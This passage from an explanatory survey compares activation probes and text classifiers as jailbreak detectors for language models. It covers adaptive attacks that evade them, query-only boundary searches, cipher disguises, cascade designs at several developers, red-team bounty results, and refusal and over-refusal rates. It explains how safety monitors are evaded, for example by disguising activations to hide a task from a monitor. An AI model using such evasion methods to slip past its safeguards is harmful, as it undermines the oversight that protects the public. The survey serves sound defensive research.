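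Later studies mostly confirm that probes are vulnerable, but the results vary by model and by attack. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the probe on a Llama model caught most of the attacks chosen to evade it, but a similar probe on Mistral caught none of the adapted attacks. Aremu and colleagues tested four families of attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, at a 1% false positive rate. On AutoDAN, covered in the previous section, the probe missed fewer attacks than either text guard. The results for the other three were:

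| Attack family | Missed by Llama Guard 3 | Missed by Qwen3Guard | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% |

The probe was clearly the best of the three detectors on two of the four families, Jailbroken and AutoDAN, but it was slightly worse than the other two on DeepInception and far behind Qwen3Guard on Multilingual. Activations were therefore not consistently harder to disguise than text, even when no one had tried to disguise them.

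Some newer defences, such as the activation watermark described in the previous section, change the model to make its activations harder to manipulate. Another trains a model to keep its activations consistent when an attack is present. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares this method with training for consistent outputs, using an automated attacker trained separately against each model. Without a defence, prompt injections succeeded nearly every time. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they succeeded 37.0% of the time after training on activations and 57.4% after training on outputs, although training on outputs had done better against fixed attacks. On a small Gemma model, neither method withstood the attacker, and on Phi-4-reasoning, training on outputs gave more protection but made the model less useful. Training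 on activations therefore helps against some adaptive attackers, but a defence that fails 37% of the time is far too weak to rely on.

### What the attacker can see

Companies that keep their models closed have an obvious advantage, because outsiders can't see the activations or the probe's scores. But outsiders can't see the scores of a private text classifier either. Much of the apparent advantage of probes comes from comparing a private probe with a public guard model that anyone can download. Secrecy does favour probes in some situations, as these four cases show:

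| Situation | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, secret detector | Attacker can practise on other classifiers | Attacker can practise on other models |
| Closed model, leaked detector | Attacker can run the classifier at home | Attacker has the probe's weights but no activations to apply them to |
| Open-weight model, secret detector | Attacker can practise on other classifiers | Attacker can train a close copy of the probe |
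| Open-weight model, leaked detector | Attacker can run the classifier at home | Attacker can run the probe at home |

The second row is the best case for activations, because a leaked probe is nearly useless without the model, whereas a leaked text classifier works on its own. The third row is the best case for text. A company that hosts an open-weight model can keep a text classifier and its training data private. Keeping a probe secret gives less protection because, as Aremu and colleagues found, an attacker can train a probe on the same model and get nearly the same direction. A secret watermark key avoids this problem, but if it leaks, the company has to fine-tune the model again with a new key, which is more work than training a new probe.

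In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much keeping the detectors secret contributed to the difference.

An attacker can still see whether a closed system blocked a request. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack used only this information to defeat text classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it needed 660,000 queries for Anthropic's and 800,000 for OpenAI's. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, so the main obstacle is their number. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, but so many flagged requests would probably get an ordinary account banned. The institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns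 across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

A probe that blocks requests reveals the same information, so it may be vulnerable to the same kind of search. A defender can avoid this by recording alarms without telling the user, as Aremu and colleagues assume, but then harmful answers reach the user before anyone reviews them.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguise can make a model less capable, because the model has to deal with the disguise as well as the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbreaking them, and checking the answers. If $B$ is the model's normal accuracy and $J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the cost is

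$$\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

Eight attacks reduced the model's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%, and the reduction varied even among attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals.

In Anthropic's test of two disguises on hard science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, which are relative drops of 56% and 34%. The questions have four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. The model therefore kept about 15% of its above-chance accuracy under the first disguise and 49% under the second. The two scores average about 41%, but an attacker can use the better disguise, so a defender needs to know the smallest loss of accuracy at which an attack still evades the detector. A wide spread between disguises suggests that this loss could be well below the average, as Cunningham and colleagues worried.

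Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which gives some protection against misuse, but this protection shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A major reason for the smaller loss is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

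Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each attack got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests. Complex ciphers got past it between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack got past it between 92% and 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Versions of this attack that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce ability more. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise companies not to rely on attacks weakening the model when they argue that it is safe.

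Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on difficult work. In the same study, they lowered performance by 21.8% on the questions that need the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly test knowledge. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

These performance losses all come from attacks on refusals and text classifiers. We have much less evidence on how much disguising activations reduces performance. Bailey and colleagues found that a model wrote incorrect database code more often when they disguised its activations to hide the task from a monitor. If this also holds for harmful tasks, probes could make even undetected attacks less useful. But the result comes from one kind of task on older models, and the performance lost by evading text classifiers has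 already fallen sharply as models have improved.

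## Running probes and text classifiers together

Neither probes nor text classifiers are consistently harder to evade, so a defender who can run both has a reason to. But a second detector helps only if it catches attacks the first misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second adds only overhead and false alarms.

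The number of false alarms depends on how the defender combines the detectors. If either one can block an exchange, their false alarms add up, as they did in Microsoft's email challenge. An ensemble instead merges the scores, usually by averaging them, and compares the result with a single threshold.

Suppose each detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 on harmless inputs and 4 on attacks, and follow a normal distribution. If the two scores have correlation $\rho$ within each group, their average has the same means but a standard deviation of

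$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

The less correlated the scores are, the less the two groups overlap. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate, the ensemble's recall is:

| Correlation between the two scores | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as one detector) | 82% |
| 0.9 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0 | 99% |

A defender with a labelled set of attacks can check this by running the second detector on the attacks the first one misses and counting how many it catches.

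### Do probes and text classifiers miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other smaller, on the recorded attacks they had used to test the probe. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. At the same refusal rate, pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also let through fewer attacks than pairing the two text classifiers, although the text-only pair costs more to run.

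The team tuned each pair's mixing weights on the same attacks it used to score the pair, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. The effect is probably small, since each pair had only one number to tune and equal weights did almost as well when the probe was paired with the Haiku classifier. A defender should still choose the weights on separate data or use equal ones.

The reason the probe complements the text classifier is less clear. The two text classifiers came from the same training pipeline, so their agreement isn't surprising. Unlike them, the probe reads activations, but it also uses a different underlying model. A text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might also have complemented the Haiku classifier, but the experiment didn't include one. If the underlying model matters, a defender without access to activations could get some of the same benefit by combining two text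 classifiers from different makers, trained on different data.

The correlations were also measured on recorded attacks, none of which were designed to get past both detectors. An adaptive attacker only needs to find one kind of prompt that both miss, even if the detectors often disagree on other prompts.

### One exchange in Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 is both an ensemble and a cascade. It guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and handled each exchange as follows:

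1. While the model writes its answer, the probe scores the activations and keeps a running average.
2. If the score stays below a first threshold, the answer goes ahead. This happens in about 94.5% of exchanges.
3. In the other 5.5%, an exchange classifier built on Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is above a second threshold.

The final score is

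$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose a chemistry question gets 2.0 from the probe and −1.0 from the classifier. Taken separately, these scores correspond to an 88% and a 27% probability of harm. The final score is

$$0.55\times 2.0+0.45\times(-1.0)=0.65,$$

or a probability of about 66%. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. The classifier could have cleared it only with a score below about −2.4. It can therefore overrule the probe, but only if it is quite confident.

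In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000, fewer than 1 in 100 of those escalated. So many false alarms are acceptable because they only use some extra computation. Missed attacks are more serious because an attack that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the classifier. If the probe escalates 97% of attacks, the system can catch at most 97%.

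### Where the savings come from

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Anthropic had earlier built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second uses $c_2$, the total is $0.33c_2 + 0.10c_2 = 0.43c_2$, most of it from the first stage. A probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with one and escalates 5.5% of traffic uses about $0.055c_2$, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

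The production system needs 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous system, which had separate input and output classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That comparison overstates the probe's benefit, because the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues built for their own tests refused 0.073% of traffic, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused only 0.036%. The probe greatly reduced the compute needed to run the system, but it didn't lower the refusal rate.

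### One serious failure in 198,000 attempts

Hired testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack that worked on all eight target questions. The three newest systems compare as follows, with the previous system's computing cost set to 100:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
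|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

One, two and five failures are too few to rank these three systems, although Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of those they tested. If the production system and the text cascade were equally vulnerable per attempt, the production system would still have had at most one of their six failures about half the time. Even the previous system, with 13 failures in 695,000 attempts, isn't clearly worse, because the same calculation gives a 15% chance of a gap at least that large between two equally vulnerable systems.

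The paper also reports that the production system had the longest time to a first vulnerability, 30 hours. But that system had only one vulnerability, and a system with five has more chances to include one found quickly, so this comparison favours systems with fewer vulnerabilities.

The tests also differed. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. These changes should have made the testers more effective, which counts in the newer systems' favour. But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the text cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so finding none in a reward programme is weak evidence that none exist.

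During development, bugs in the software around the detectors sometimes worked as jailbreaks, so Anthropic recommends testing the complete system and not only its classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues have published two sets of headline figures, each for a different system. On the web page for their presentation at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they report a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 test queries for the cascade of two text classifiers. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they report a 40-fold reduction, a 0.05% refusal rate and more than 1,700 hours of testing for the production system with the probe. Both reductions are relative to the exchange classifier alone.

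### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a prompted Gemini model in a different way. Their cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{block} & s\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

Google's cascade uses only the probe's score when it is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and otherwise uses only the language model's verdict. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 3. The chemistry question, with a probe score of 2.0, would go to the language model. If that model classified it as harmless, Google's cascade would allow it, whereas Anthropic's weighted score would lead to a refusal. If the probe's score were 3.5, Google's cascade would block the question without running the language model, while Anthropic's would still run the classifier.

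Anthropic's rule uses more information, because a probe score just below the upper threshold still counts toward the final decision. Google's rule needs only a yes or no from the second stage, so it works with any language model that can answer a question, including one that gives no usable score.

When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. According to the paper, a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so either the escalated prompts were unusually short or the two figures refer to different settings. Using Flash more often than in the best setting made the results worse, because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.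 Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the combination is more accurate, but much stronger evidence that it uses less compute. The experiment covered only prompts about cyberattacks, and the cascade never checked the model's answers.

### What developers said they ran in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI added probes, which it calls "activation classifiers". According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the probes monitor the two larger models in that family, Sol and Terra, as the models generate answers. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. This limits how much harmful text the user can read before the check finishes, and a false alarm causes only a short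 delay.

The company also runs a two-stage cascade on all conversations. The first stage uses both probes and text classifiers to detect conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, harmful or not, and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. The second stage is a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy. Disguising the intent of a question about a virus doesn't prevent escalation, because an innocent question about the same virus would be escalated too. As a result, the compute-intensive second stage has to process a lot of harmless science.

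OpenAI tested the whole cascade on deliberately difficult cases:

| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check catches it, these numbers show how much the two checks' errors overlap. If the checks missed cases independently, overall recall would have been about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one percentage point over checking the answer alone. The card gives no false positive rate with these figures, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's.

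In every round of testing before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Its testers could read the second stage's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips, found a jailbreak that left the model's ability almost intact. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0% on a set of cybersecurity tasks when jailbroken, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI adapted the safeguards to it.

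OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a design that had changed little by September. Four private testing firms, which could see which stage had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company patched them. The model itself had also become harder to jailbreak, so the detectors can't account for all of the improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

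The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Anthropic's recent models usually switch to a weaker model when a classifier flags an exchange. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the topics that trigger the classifiers on Claude Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says the classifiers flag so much in cybersecurity that Fable 5 performs about as well there as Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over. The safeguards of Fable 5.1, released in September, block largely the same risky exchanges, though Anthropic now permits some searching for software vulnerabilities.

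Google's most detailed account is still by Kramár and colleagues. They report that Gemini uses probes to detect cyberattacks, but they present the cascade only as an experiment. All these accounts predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, whose safeguards may differ.

### The July 2026 leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared complete systems from four developers. Their organisation, FAR.AI, combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains, four covering weapons and one covering cyberattacks:

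| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The gap between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. The zeros are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the attacks were fixed in advance and never adapted to a model's responses. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero here in the same month that OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for it.

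Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the model's written reasoning and its activations, and also run independent filters on inputs and outputs. The filters should be able to handle common encodings and take the earlier conversation into account. Timm and colleagues also recommend training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing it with combinations of jailbreaks instead of one at a time.

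This is sensible advice, but the leaderboard doesn't show which layers matter. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before it introduced activation classifiers, also had no universal jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly even though Google had published its work on probes months earlier. Google's probes covered only cyberattacks and may not have been active on the interface the testers used. The results fit the view that sustained work on several layers improves defenses, but they don't isolate the effect of inspecting activations.

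### Choosing a combination

A defender without a large budget can still build a cascade. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes a written policy and classifies whether a text breaks it. In the model's technical report, OpenAI warns that it can be too slow and costly to run on every text, and says that it runs smaller classifiers before its internal version. OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained for one complex risk may perform better on that risk than gpt-oss-safeguard.

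The first stage has to recognise the attacks that matter, so a perplexity filter would be a poor choice. The defender can also send a small random sample of unflagged exchanges to the second stage to estimate how many attacks the first stage misses on live traffic.

| Defender | Check on all traffic | Check on suspicious cases | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| API customer, with no access to activations | Small text classifier on prompts and on outside material such as emails | Prompted judge or open safety model that reads the prompt and answer together | Choose two detectors with different makers and training data, so that they are less likely to miss the same attacks |
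| Open-weight deployer | Probe on the hosted model | Text classifier that reads the whole exchange | Keep the text classifier and its training data private, because attackers can train a close copy of the probe |
| Model developer | Probe that keeps scoring while the model writes | Exchange classifier, with its score and the probe's combined | Recheck the probe, thresholds and mixing weights after every model update, and pay outsiders to attack the complete system |
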